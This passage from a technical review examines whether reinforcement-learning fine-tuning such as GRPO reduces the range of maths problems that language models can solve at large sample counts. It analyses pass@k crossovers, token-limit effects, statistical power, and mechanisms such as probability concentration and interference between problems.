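Six of the nine pairs of curves cross, but only one crossing passes the test. Even there, the band drops below zero only from k = 114, and by less than 0.001. That crossing also fails once Yang corrects for the number of tests, since running many tests at the 5% level will produce some positive results by chance. Yang used Holm's correction, which requires a smaller p-value when there are more tests. The smallest p-value had to be below 0.0125 among the first four models in the table and below 0.01 among the other five, so neither 0.017 nor 0.029 is low enough. When Yang repeated the DeepScaleR comparison on 500 fresh problems, the trained model stayed ahead up to k = 64, the largest value tested.

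Yue and colleagues had used the first four models in the table as evidence. Yang's re-test used a different mix of problems and a limit of about 8,000 tokens instead of 16,384. The lower limit probably mattered little for the three Qwen models, since it cut off no more than 2% of the answers from either version. At k = 128, the trained versions of these three models were behind by 0.017 to 0.025. All four curves crossed in the expected direction, but this is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the models answered the same 1,000 problems. The re-test shows that the evidence for each model was weaker than the plots suggested, but not that the models kept their coverage.

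### How a token limit can create or hide a crossover

Because unfinished answers score zero, a tight limit tends to hurt starting models more, as they often write longer or less disciplined answers. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B and its starting model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits:

| Token limit | Starting model's answers cut off | Trained model's answers cut off | D(1) | D(k) at the largest k | Result |
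|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 30.6% | 12.2% | +0.191 | +0.005 (k = 64) | No crossing |
| 16k | 15.5% | 1.9% | +0.083 | −0.011 (k = 256) | Visible crossing, not supported |
| 32k | 5.6% | 0.4% | +0.076 | −0.015 (k = 64) | Supported crossover |

The 8k-token limit cut off nearly a third of the starting model's answers. This exaggerated training's benefit at k = 1 and hid the loss at larger k. With a higher limit, the starting model caught up with the trained model and then overtook it. Even the 32k result has a weakness, because half of the problems came from DeepScaleR's training data and neither half alone supports a crossover.

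In programming, a tight limit had the opposite effect. With 8k tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL had higher pass@1 than their shared starting model on 542 problems, with no supported crossover. With 2k tokens, the limit cut off half of the starting model's answers but 61% to 82% of the trained models' answers, and both trained models scored significantly lower than the starting model at every k up to 64. Someone who saw only the 2k results would conclude that training had made the models worse at programming.

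In *GlyphBench* (2026), even a limit of 32k tokens cut off 22.55% of a starting model's answers to a collection of reasoning puzzles, but only 6.54% after reinforcement learning. Sometimes a higher limit changes almost nothing. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the starting model for two of the nine models above, failed to finish 78% of its answers at 8k and 77% at 32k, and its pass@1 stayed at 0.043. It doesn't stop writing, which helps explain why the two models trained from it stayed ahead throughout. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens cut truncation from 9.6% to 3.2% but changed the selected set of problems no more than a repeat at the same limit did. Researchers therefore have to check whether the limit matters in each comparison, by reporting how often each model hits it and trying a higher one.

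### A cleaner comparison

To deal with both the limit and the overlap with training data, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that appeared in DeepScaleR's training set, and fixed the analysis plan before sampling. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem, with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

| Trained model | D(1) | D(128) | Cut off, starting / trained | First k at which the trained model is behind (95% interval) |
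|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +0.076 | −0.020 | 7.8% / 0.7% | 11 to 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +0.114 | −0.021 | 7.8% / 0.03% | 12 to 63 |
| AceReason-7B | +0.053 | +0.008 | 2.8% / 0.2% | 34 or later, if at all |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +0.037 | −0.001 | 2.8% / 7.6% | 6 or later, if at all |

Both 1.5-billion-parameter models show a supported crossover, and both results remain after correction for multiple tests. The losses are small; a loss of 0.020 is a net difference of 21 problems out of 1,060. ProRL's long training did not prevent a loss. Neither 7-billion-parameter model shows a supported loss. Skywork-OR1 hit the token limit more often than its starting model, which should have made a loss more likely to appear.

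The comparison involves only two starting models, one for the two smaller models and another for the two larger ones, and the training recipes also differ. This is not enough evidence to conclude that larger models escape the problem.

The token limit still affected the smaller starting model more than its trained versions, but this can't explain the loss at k = 128. If the starting model had finished more of its answers, it could only have solved more problems, putting the trained models further behind. The trained model's lead at small k might disappear, however. Yang calculated that DeepScaleR's crossover would still be supported even if 83% of the starting model's failed, cut-off answers had been right. If all of them had been right, the lead at k = 1 would shrink to 0.0005, leaving a loss at large k without a clear gain at small k.

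Yang also looked at problems where the token limit had little or no effect. On the 647 problems where it cut off at most 5% of either model's answers, the test still supported DeepScaleR's crossover. On the 342 problems where neither model hit the limit, the loss of coverage at k = 128 was only 0.003 and not significant. Those problems are probably easier, so there was less coverage to lose.

### Why a failed test does not rule out a crossover

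A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Yang estimated it by fitting a statistical model to each pair's results and then simulating new experiments in which the fitted loss was real. For DeepScaleR on the 1,060 problems, the test for a loss at any k had a power of 81%. For ProRL at 16k tokens, with 1,000 problems and 256 samples each, the power was only 21%. If ProRL's loss was as small as the fitted model implied, about 0.009 at k = 256, the test would miss it about four times in five. The lack of a significant result for ProRL in the table of nine models is therefore weak evidence that it kept its coverage. Yang did find a supported crossover for the same model on the new problems with a higher token limit.

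More samples per problem are a poor way to raise power. The variance of the estimated gap is

Var(D(k)) = (1/m) × (variance of the true gap between problems + average sampling variance within a problem)

Taking more samples per problem shrinks only the second term in the brackets, while adding problems shrinks the whole expression. Yang compared two ways of dividing about a million answers on DeepScaleR at 16k tokens. At the strict 1% significance level, 4,000 problems with 128 samples per model gave a power of 88%, while 1,000 problems with 512 samples per model gave 49%.

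Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, reached a similar conclusion about average accuracy. They borrowed a formula from survey research, where people in one household give less information than the same number of strangers. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem, n attempts are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 128 attempts are worth 9.3 and 512 are worth 9.8, and the value can never exceed 10. The correlation comes mainly from differences in difficulty: one success suggests that the problem is easy, so another success is likely. This formula does not apply directly to pass@k, where a late attempt can still be the first to succeed.

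Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise and that averaging several answers gave much more power. But many of those evaluations had only one or a few answers per question, so there was a lot of prediction noise to remove. With over a hundred samples per problem, much less remains, at least for average accuracy.

Still, the number of samples per problem has to reach the values of k where the loss occurs. ProRL's curve at 16k tokens falls below the starting model's only around k = 56, so with 64 samples per problem, Yang's test would have a power of only 9% even with 32,000 problems. With 256 samples per problem, 8,000 problems would give it a power of 98%. The curves for the two 7-billion-parameter models stop at k = 128, so they would not show a loss that began at several hundred samples.

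## How rewarding sampled successes concentrates probability

A small loss of coverage remains after the re-tests, at least in the 1.5-billion-parameter models. This is puzzling because a trained model can fall behind at large k only if its chance of solving some problems drops, yet training rewards only correct answers. The loss occurs partly because training favours answers the model already gives often, and partly because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so learning to solve one can make another harder.

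### Common answers get more reinforcement

GRPO can reinforce only the correct answers it samples. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer.

The same arithmetic applies when a problem has several routes to the answer. Suppose the model uses one correct method with probability 0.30 and another with probability 0.03. On average, eight rollouts contain 2.4 uses of the common method and 0.24 of the rare one. Every correct rollout in a group has the same advantage, so the common method gets ten times as much reinforcement. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, worked out how the gap grows in a simplified model with one adjustable score per method. If the two methods have probabilities π₁ and π₂, one update changes log(π₁/π₂) on average by

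η × A⁺ × G × (π₁ − π₂)

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ the advantage of a correct rollout (which they treat as fixed) and G the number of rollouts. The change is positive whenever the first method is ahead, and a wider gap makes the next change larger. Once π₂ is well below 1/G, most groups miss the rare method altogether. It then loses probability whenever the other method gains, because probabilities add up to 1.

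The reward doesn't correct this, because it depends only on the total probability of a right answer. A model that always uses one correct method scores as well as a model that uses ten equally often. Lochab and colleagues trained a toy policy with three correct outputs. When one started with a higher probability than the others, the policy concentrated on it. When all three started equally likely, GRPO amplified whichever one it happened to sample most, so the policy still concentrated on a single output, selected by chance.

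The number of rollouts matters in a less obvious way. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group produces an update but contains no example of a rare correct method. If the model solves the problem with probability p, and uses the rare method with probability q, the answer is

(1 − q)^G − (p − q)^G − (1 − p)^G

The first term is the probability that a group doesn't contain the rare method. The other two subtract the cases where such a group is entirely right or entirely wrong, since those give no update. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.02, the probability of an update from a group without the rare method is 48% for two rollouts, 84% for eight, 52% for 32 and 8% for 128. The risk is highest at intermediate sizes because very small groups often give no update and very large ones usually include the rare method.

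Plyusov and colleagues saw this pattern in a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it ended up concentrated on a small share of the correct answers. When they trained language models, groups of eight rollouts gave a higher pass@1 than groups of two but a lower pass@256, on both AIME 2025 and IFEval, a test of following instructions. Some of that difference may arise because groups of two give fewer updates, so the model changes less.

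### Why problems have to affect each other

Concentrating probability on one correct method does not by itself lower pass@k, because pass@k on a single problem depends only on the total probability of a correct answer. If the probability of the common method rises from 0.30 to 0.90 while that of the rare one falls from 0.03 to 0.001, the total rises from 0.33 to 0.901, and pass@k improves at every k even though the rare method has almost disappeared.

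Wu and colleagues proved a version of this point by treating each question separately and finding the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty for leaving the starting model. That policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is at least 1, so pass@k cannot fall and the correct answers keep their relative probabilities. Lochab and colleagues found that these relative probabilities change because they studied plain gradient steps without a KL penalty. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, reached a similar result to Wu and colleagues for gradient training. If every problem had its own policy and each update followed the exact average gradient, the model would not get worse at any problem, although small random groups can cause temporary drops. Bay and Yearick simulated GRPO on 6,000 problems, each represented only by its own success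 probability, and even the hardest problems improved.

A lasting loss therefore has to come from what problems share. Plyusov and colleagues also trained on mazes with exactly one correct path each, and found that pass@k could still fall. No maze had a second correct path to lose, so the fall can't have come from a narrower choice of methods within each problem.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, describe the cause as negative interference. For a small step, training on answer y to problem x changes the log-probability of answer y′ to another problem x′ by about

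η × A(x, y) × [∇ log π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y′ | x′)]

Each gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more likely. Rewarding one answer also makes the other more likely if the two directions are similar, and less likely if they are opposed.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 40,000 mathematics problems and found that a set of correct answers written by the starting model became less likely as training went on. Average pass@256 on four benchmarks dropped below the starting model's after about 300 steps. Between pairs of checkpoints, pass@128 tended to fall more when the likelihood of earlier correct answers fell more. This link suggests that the model lost some ability, rather than only switching to different correct answers. Across three models and four benchmarks, GRPO lowered pass@k at the largest k in 10 of 12 comparisons.

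They call this pattern winner-take-all. Problems the model is already likely to solve supply most of the learning signal, and the methods that work on them spread to other problems. Their best example comes from the Minerva benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, and the model gradually switched to it, although code had been more accurate on Minerva. Pass@1 on Minerva still rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, but pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%. The switch and the loss happened in the same run, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only the style.

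### Training as a shift between shared strategies

Liu's model of the process is simple enough to work out by hand. It has a fixed list of strategies that all problems share. Strategy j solves problem x with probability q_xj, and the language model picks strategy j with probability w_j, so its chance of solving problem x is the sum of w_j × q_xj over all strategies. Let f_j be the average of q_xj over the training problems. After an amount of training τ, the new weights are

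w_j = w0_j exp(τ f_j) / Σ_i w0_i exp(τ f_i)

or, for short, w ∝ w0 exp(τf), where w0 holds the starting weights. This is known as an exponential tilt. It is exact for an idealized method called natural policy gradient and approximate for GRPO. Liu's numerical check found GRPO very close to the tilt, but it used a simplified GRPO that scales advantages by the average success rate instead of by the spread within each group.

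In the tilt, a strategy gains probability because it solves more of the training problems, even if the model rarely used it at first. The sampling effect described earlier instead favours strategies that are already common. Real training may involve both effects.

Suppose strategy A always solves eight of ten problems, strategy B always solves the other two, and the model initially uses each half the time. Then f is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. At τ = 10, the ratio of A's weight to B's is exp(10 × 0.6), or about 403 to 1.

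| τ | Weight of B | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.0001 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At τ = 10, the trained model does better than the starting model with one or two samples and worse with three or more. Most of the gain in pass@1 comes before any visible loss in pass@64. Between τ = 5 and τ = 10, pass@1 rises by only 0.03 while pass@64 falls by 0.16. By τ = 10, a group of eight rollouts on one of B's problems contains a success only 2% of the time, so GRPO would have little chance of recovering B.

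### When a higher average has to cost something

Liu's main theorem assumes that each strategy can solve at least one problem that no other strategy can. Under that assumption, every change of weights that raises pass@1 lowers the chance of success on at least one problem. The weights add up to 1, so if one strategy gains weight, another must lose it, and the model becomes less likely to solve the problems that only the second strategy can solve.

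Instead of strict exclusivity, it is enough that each strategy has some problems that it solves with probability at least d and that each of the other M − 1 strategies solves with probability at most ε, where (M − 1)ε is less than d/2. Liu also gives an exact condition under which a gain without any loss is impossible. This is the case if and only if every problem can be given a positive weight so that all strategies have the same weighted total. In the example above, a weight of 1 for each of A's problems and 4 for each of B's gives both strategies a total of 8.

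Being the best strategy for some problem is not enough, as Liu's counterexample shows. The entries are probabilities of success:

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Problem 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Problem 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each of the three strategies is the best one for a different problem. A model that uses the first strategy 60% of the time and the second 40% solves the three problems with probabilities 0.96, 0.94 and 0.50. If it switches entirely to the third, the probabilities become 0.96, 0.96 and 1.00. Average pass@1 rises by 0.17, and the model is no less likely to solve any of the problems. Pass@1 can also rise without lowering the probability on any problem if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem.

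A loss on one problem doesn't have to produce a crossover either. At large k, a model solves everything except its hardest problems, so which model is ahead depends on those problems. Liu therefore adds a second condition, that only strategies with a success rate below the starting model's pass@1 can solve that model's hardest problems. Training reduces the weight on those strategies, which makes the hardest problems even harder, so the trained model must fall behind once k is large enough.

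This condition guarantees a crossover, but a crossover can also happen without it. In a variant of the worked example, A solves seven problems every time and an eighth only 10% of the time, while B still solves the other two. Training then moves the weights from 50:50 to 80:20. The hardest problem is now one that only A can solve, so training makes it easier. The trained model is ahead with up to three samples, behind with four to ten, and ahead again from 11 onwards. Liu's main text reports no crossovers in 400 simulated cases where the second condition failed, but the appendix gives the share as 15%.

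How far the theorem applies to real models depends on how specialized their strategies are, which Liu did not measure. The only evidence from a language model is a set of published pass@k curves for Qwen2.5-7B. On Omni-MATH, GRPO led by 14.9 points at k = 1 but trailed by 0.8 points at k = 256. On MATH500, the curves did not cross. These results are consistent with the theory, but also with most other explanations of a crossover.

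### What a fixed list of strategies leaves out

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model solves and can only trade pass@k for pass@1. That conclusion is built into the model. The list of strategies never changes, nor does the success rate of any strategy on any problem, so training can only alter how often the model picks each one. The theorem does not cover a model that learns a new strategy or gets better at carrying out an old one. The small model that learned to combine several rewriting rules into one step did the former, and the specification-writing model that stayed ahead at every k up to 256 may have done either. (Liu's appendix also assumes that every strategy has some chance on every problem, which contradicts exclusivity, but the short proof above does not need that assumption.)

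The proof holds for any change of weights, whether it comes from reinforcement learning or SFT. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with SFT and with the algorithm from *DAPO*, and drew 256 samples per question. On Minerva, SFT gained 28 questions and lost 18, while *DAPO*'s algorithm gained 12 and lost 34. Both methods lost some questions, as the theorem would suggest. The two runs differed by 16 questions in both losses and gains, but the theorem does not cover gains.

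Wu and colleagues offer a looser account, in which the starting model limits the training but does not determine its result. Training reinforces answers that the model can produce within a realistic number of samples, so most of the trained model's successes are on questions the starting model could already solve. A rare correct answer can still become common if the model samples it during training, and other correct answers can become too rare to sample. To check for such shifts, they measured each model's perplexity on solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4, which is lower when the model gives a solution higher probability. On AIME 2024 questions that only the starting model could solve, perplexity rose from 1.70 under the starting model to 2.12 under the trained ProRL model. On OlympiadBench questions that only the ProRL model could solve, it fell from 1.65 to 1.38. It rose most, from 8.76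 to 14.91, on AIME 2024 questions that neither model could solve. These changes are in the direction the account predicts, though the AIME comparisons rest on a handful of questions.

### Training on problems the model can already solve

In the worked example, most of the loss came late, after pass@1 had nearly stopped rising. Chen and colleagues observed the same pattern in the 7-billion-parameter model described earlier, which lost coverage over the last 15 of its 20 passes through the data while pass@1 barely changed. They call this overtraining, which means continuing to update on problems where the measure of interest can no longer improve.

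For a problem with success probability p, the benefit of a small increase in p is the derivative of pass@k:

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

With k = 256, this is 256 at p = 0 but about 4 × 10^−13 at p = 1/8. If one of the eight rollouts is correct and the true success rate is also 1/8, pass@256 is already 1 to 14 decimal places. Only problems with no success among the eight rollouts would then have room to improve. Yet more and more of the training was on other problems, as the share with seven or eight successes grew from 16% to 64% over the run.

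However, one success in eight is weak evidence that the success rate is 1/8. A problem that the model solves 0.5% of the time has at least one success in 4% of groups, and its pass@256 is only 0.72. Chen and colleagues allow for this uncertainty in a second calculation, which is the basis of their training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating. If all success rates are equally likely before sampling, groups with no success still account for 97% of the expected benefit at k = 256.

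The derivative explains why late updates bring so little gain at k = 256, but not why they do harm. If an update on an easy problem affected only that problem, pass@256 would stay the same. The harm has to come through the shared weights, as in Liu's model or the interference Nguyen and colleagues describe.

Chen and colleagues' experiment with restricted training, described earlier, suggests that updates on easier problems do more damage, but it did not separate a problem's difficulty from the kind of feedback the model received. Each run used only problems with a certain number of successes among eight rollouts. The method did not compare rollouts within a group, so eight wrong answers still produced an update that made all eight less likely, whereas GRPO would have made no update. The zero-success run therefore only discouraged wrong answers, while the run with eight successes only encouraged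 right ones. The damage could come from training on easy problems or from rewarding right answers. Giving right answers less weight on all problems reduced the loss of pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 9.8 points to between 4 and 5, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

The zero-success group also includes problems the model can sometimes solve. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 tries, yet 66% of its groups of eight tries contain no success.

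Two simpler changes also preserved coverage. All the trained models in this table gave reduced weight to right answers, and the scores are percentages on OlympiadBench:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.5 | 78.5 |
| 20 passes, all problems | 38.5 | 73.7 |
| 5 passes, all problems | 36.3 | 77.4 |
| 20 passes, skipping problems with six or more successes | 37.9 | 77.2 |

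Skipping the easiest problems lowered pass@1 by 0.6 points and recovered 3.5 points of pass@256. Each figure comes from a single run on one training set. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar result when training only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong. On Minerva, their 7-billion-parameter model reached a pass@256 of 71.7%, compared with 60.7% after ordinary GRPO and 66.9% before training. They also added a penalty for losing the starting model's answers, so the choice of problems may not explain the whole improvement.

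Chen and colleagues also followed individual problems through the ordinary run, using 976 problems from three benchmarks outside the training set. The starting model had failed 265 of them in all 256 tries. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once, but after 20 passes it solved only 38. By then it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model could solve. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter model on OlympiadBench. Between steps 30 and 300, the number of newly solved questions fell from 13 to 5, and the number no longer solved rose from 22 to 61.

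Some of these changes are sampling noise, but the losses are much better established than the gains. If a problem's success rate had not changed, five correct answers would all fall in the later set of 256 samples only 3% of the time. By the end of Chen and colleagues' run, three of the 38 gained problems had at least five correct answers, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five before training.

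## Which problems are lost, and what controlled runs show

Before training, ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Both problems belong to a set of 1,060 competition problems on which Yang confirmed crossovers for two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Yang also used this set to find out which problems account for the loss.

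### Equally hard problems, different outcomes

The two AIME problems started at about the same success rate but ended up at about 0.82 and 0. RLVR is commonly pictured as a curve that turns each problem's old success rate p into a new one, q, so that easy problems get easier and problems below some break-even point get harder. Such a curve can't account for both AIME results, because it gives only one q for each p.

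Chance can't explain the difference in q. When Yang split the trained model's answers into two halves, the first problem had 53 and 52 successes out of 64, and the second had none in either half. The two problems could still differ in p, because 14 successes in 128 attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 17%. A steep enough curve could then pass through both points. Yang therefore worked out how steep any single curve would have to be to fit the whole set:

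steepest slope ≥ √( n × V / E[p(1 − p)] )

Here n is the number of attempts the starting model made at each problem, V is the average variance of q among problems with the same number of successes, and E is an average over problems. More attempts give a more precise estimate of p, so under a single smooth curve V should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n. For ProRL, increasing n from 16 to 128 reduced V by only about 28%. The required slope rose from 2.5 to 5.9, while the steepest part of Yang's fitted curve had a slope of 2.8. A second test, using the split answers, rejected a single curve in all 20 comparisons, although many of these shared a starting model or test problems.

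### How spread lowers pass@k

If problems with the same p end up with different values of q, pass@k is lower than the average q would suggest. This follows from Jensen's inequality. For any k of 2 or more,

E[ 1 − (1 − q)^k ] < 1 − (1 − E[q])^k

whenever q varies. The chance of at least one success rises steeply while q is small and then levels off. Raising one problem's q therefore adds less than lowering another's by the same amount takes away.

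The two AIME problems have an average q of 0.41. If both had that rate, their pass@2 would be 0.65 and their pass@128 practically 1. Their actual rates are 0.82 and 0, so pass@2 is 0.48 and pass@128 is 0.50. Training raised the pair's pass@1 from 0.11 to 0.41 but lowered its pass@128 from practically 1 to 0.50.

Yang estimated the distribution of q at each level of p, then replaced it with its average to see how much the spread in q matters overall. ProRL's crossover disappeared, and its gap at k = 128 changed from −0.021 to +0.006. DeepScaleR's crossover moved from k = 23 to k = 51, and its gap shrank from −0.020 to −0.005. Both results depend on the estimated distributions, but they suggest that the spread accounts for most of the loss.

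### Hard problems improve on average, but many do not improve

Ignoring the spread also gives a misleading picture of hard problems. Yang described the link between old and new success rates with

log-odds(q) = β × log-odds(p) + γ

where the log-odds of p are log(p/(1 − p)). If β is above 1, problems below some break-even rate get harder. A single curve fitted to ProRL had β = 1.81, and it predicts that a problem solved 1% of the time falls to about 0.3%. When the fit allowed for spread, β dropped to 0.84, and the predicted average for such problems rose to about 7%. The slope was below 1 in all ten comparisons that Yang refitted this way.

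That average is a poor guide to a typical hard problem, because large gains on a minority of hard problems raised it even though many others dropped to zero. The starting model solved 27 of the competition problems exactly once in 128 attempts. ProRL did better on 11 of them, failed every time on 12, and again solved the other four once. DeepScaleR also did better on 11, but failed every time on the other 16. Among the problems each model could still solve, the median success rate was seven times the starting model's.

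Yang calls a problem locked if the starting model solved it at least once and the trained model never did. The gaps at k = 128 break down as follows:

| Trained model | Locked | Newly solved | Net change, out of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 33 | 12 | −21 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 33 | 11 | −22 |
| AceReason-7B | 14 | 22 | +8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 22 | 21 | −1 |

The locked problems make up 3.1% of the set for the two smaller models, and about 2% for the GRPO models that Yang trained for the controlled comparison below. The larger models also lost problems, but they gained about as many or more. Whether a model shows a crossover depends on both how many problems it loses and how many it gains.

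Some of these apparent losses are sampling noise. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 128 has a 37% chance of going unsolved in a new set of 128 attempts, even if training didn't change that rate. If every observed starting rate were exactly right and training had changed none of them, noise would produce about 13 locked problems. Noise also produces apparent gains, so it doesn't explain why losses outnumber gains by nearly three to one.

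With fewer samples, the two kinds of change are harder to tell apart. *What Outcome RL Buys*, by a different Yang, used eight samples per problem in its physics comparisons. In 153 cases, only the starting model succeeded, although the trained model had finished all eight answers. The reverse happened in 128 cases. More sampling overturned most of those apparent gains, so the apparent losses need the same caution.

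The best evidence that some losses are real comes from a second set of 1,000 problems, on which ProRL had 22 locked problems after 256 attempts. Yang gave the trained model another 4,096 attempts at each of the 22. It never solved 13 of them and solved two others only once. For nine of the 13, the starting model produced a complete correct solution in a fresh batch of 256 answers.

### What removing the locked problems proves

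Yang also removed the locked problems from the competition set to see whether the crossovers remained. As controls, Yang removed the same number of other problems, chosen in two ways. The table gives the trained model's lead or deficit at k = 128 and whether the statistical test still supported a crossover.

| 33 problems removed | DeepScaleR | Crossover supported | ProRL | Crossover supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
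| None | −0.020 | Yes | −0.021 | Yes |
| Locked problems | +0.012 | No | +0.011 | No |
| Problems of matching difficulty that the trained model still solved | −0.020 | Yes | −0.021 | Yes |
| Hardest problems that the starting model solved | −0.003 | No | −0.008 | Yes |

At k = 128, the contrast between the second and third rows follows arithmetically from which problems were removed, so it adds no evidence about a cause. Without locked problems, only newly solved ones remain, so the trained model cannot be behind. Removing problems that both models solved leaves the net number of losses unchanged.

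The last row is more informative, because Yang selected those problems without looking at the trained model's results. They included 18 of DeepScaleR's locked problems and 14 of ProRL's. Removing them made both deficits considerably smaller. DeepScaleR's crossover was still visible but no longer passed the test. The losses are therefore concentrated among the hardest problems that the starting model could solve, but difficulty alone does not identify which problems are lost.

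### The same wrong answer, again and again

A zero could also come from answers that ran out of tokens, or from a checker that rejected correct ones. Yang audited all 4,224 answers that DeepScaleR gave to its 33 locked problems. Of these, 99.1% ended normally with a final answer in the required format, and a more lenient checker found no correct answer that the original had missed.

On the locked problems, DeepScaleR mostly repeated the same wrong answer. On a typical locked problem, its most common wrong answer made up 51% of its attempts. On 45 similarly hard problems that it still sometimes solved, the most common answer made up only 32%. On ProRL's 22 locked problems from the other set, the average was 88%. The repeated mistake often predated training. Of the 29 locked problems on which the starting model's most common answer was also wrong, DeepScaleR's most common answer was the same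 one in 14.

One of the locked problems asks for the volume left in a unit cube after removing every point within a taxicab distance of 3/5 of any corner (the sum of the absolute differences in the three coordinates). Each corner removes a volume of 9/250. Subtracting eight of these gives 89/125, but the removed regions overlap along the cube's 12 edges, so the right answer is 179/250. The starting model got the right answer once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR answered 89/125 in 125 of its 128 attempts. In one of those, it wrote that a point lay in two regions, but then rejected the correction and returned to 89/125.

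Yang attributes the different outcomes of equally hard problems to how their wrong answers are distributed. Suppose training sharpens a model by squaring the probability of every answer and rescaling them to add up to 1. Before training, the model gives the only correct answer to each of two problems 10% of the time. If the other 90% goes to a single wrong answer, the correct one falls to 1.2%. If it is spread evenly over 90 wrong answers, the correct one rises to 53%. The reward then improves the odds of the correct answer on both problems, but this may not be enough to keep the model from losing the first.

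This account fits the repeated answers, but it assumes the sharpening. Without that assumption, Yang's derivation implies that a reward combined with an ordinary KL penalty would raise the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every problem, provided each problem had its own policy. GRPO also makes no update from a group in which every answer is wrong, so such groups can't directly make the tempting answer more likely. None of the 1,060 problems was in DeepScaleR's training data, so its losses on them must be side effects of training on other problems. *POPE* (2026) describes related interference during training, in which unrelated easy problems can hold back learning on hard ones. In its comparison, the starting model had similar success rates on the related and unrelated easy problems, so difficulty can't explain their different effects.

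### Starting from a correct solution

If a trained model goes wrong only in its first few steps, giving it a correct beginning should help. To test this, Yang took correct solutions by the starting model to the nine problems described above, gave ProRL the first part of each, and sampled 32 continuations from each cut-off point.

| Tokens of correct reasoning given | Successful continuations |
|---|---|
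| 8, 32 or 128 | 0 of 288 at each length |
| 512 | 2 of 288 |
| 2,048 | 6 of 256 |
| 4,096 | 44 of 256 (17.2%) |

The result at 4,096 tokens depends heavily on one problem, which ProRL solved in all 32 continuations. Two others account for the remaining 12 successes, and the other five had none. (The ninth solution was too short for the two longest cut-offs.)

A correct opening is clearly not enough on most of these problems, but it is less clear how deep the failure goes. The median solution had 5,813 tokens, so a 4,096-token opening may stop short of the decisive step. The experiment also didn't test the starting model from the same points. That model rarely solves these problems, so it might often fail from there too.

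### Four GRPO runs and one SFT run

Yang trained five copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on problems from one pool of 8,000 to compare methods more directly than published models allow. Four copies received 100 GRPO updates. Three used groups of 4, 8 and 16 rollouts, and the fourth used groups of 4 with a KL penalty a tenth as strong. The fifth copy received 132 SFT updates on the 1,405 problems in the pool that had reference solutions.

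The test used 3,000 new problems and a limit of 3,072 tokens. Each model first wrote 256 answers per problem. Yang then drew 4,096 fresh answers from every model on the 700 problems where at least one model had no more than eight successes. The other 2,300 problems were easy enough that counting them as solved at larger k introduced negligible error.

Sampling this many answers was necessary because 256 are too few to distinguish a success rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, since both usually produce no successes. With 4,096 answers, the chance of at least one success is 98% at the higher rate and 4% at the lower. Yang predicted the results from the first 256 answers before collecting the rest. The predictions at k = 4,096 had the wrong sign for SFT and for the GRPO run with groups of four.

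| Training | First k behind the starting model | Net problems at k = 4,096 | 95% band at k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | −10 | −29 to +9 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | −17 | −37 to +3 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | −16 | −36 to +4 |
| GRPO, groups of 4, weak KL penalty | 216 | −14 | −33 to +5 |
| SFT | Never | +24 | +7 to +41 |

All four GRPO models fell behind at around 200 samples and stayed behind, but the simultaneous band supports a crossover only for groups of 8. That band first falls entirely below zero at k = 791 and includes zero again by k = 4,096. A less demanding test, for a loss at any k, gave p-values of 0.008 for groups of 8, 0.043 for groups of 4, 0.045 for groups of 16, and 0.075 for the weak penalty. Only the result for groups of 8 would survive a correction for running four tests. The agreement among the runs adds some support, but less than four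 independent experiments would, because the runs share a starting model and test problems. SFT's lead is better established, since its band stays above zero at every k.

GRPO also reduced the variety of answers more than SFT did. On an earlier set of 1,000 problems, the starting model gave an average of 18.2 distinct final answers per problem in 256 attempts. GRPO reduced this to between 4.0 and 4.4, and SFT to 8.6. The most common answer's share rose from 51% to between 83% and 85% under GRPO, and to 69% under SFT.

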